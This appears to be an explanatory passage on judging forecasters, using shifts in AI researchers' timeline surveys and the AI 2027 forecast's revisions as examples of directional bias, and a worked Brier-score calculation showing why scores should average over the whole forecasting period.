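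A forecaster's updates can reveal a bias before the event happens. If her date moves earlier every year, readers can guess which way it will move next, and she should have moved it further already. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. One such move could be a reasonable response to ChatGPT, but several in a row would suggest researchers keep reacting too slowly. *AI 2027* moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so its next revision is harder to guess.

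Scores should cover the whole period, not only the final estimate. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for nine months, raises it to 95% for the last month, and the event happens. Her final forecast has a Brier score of almost zero, but her average over the ten months is much worse:

(9 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.0025) ÷ 10 = 0.58

A customer who had to order equipment in the third month had only the 20% to go on.
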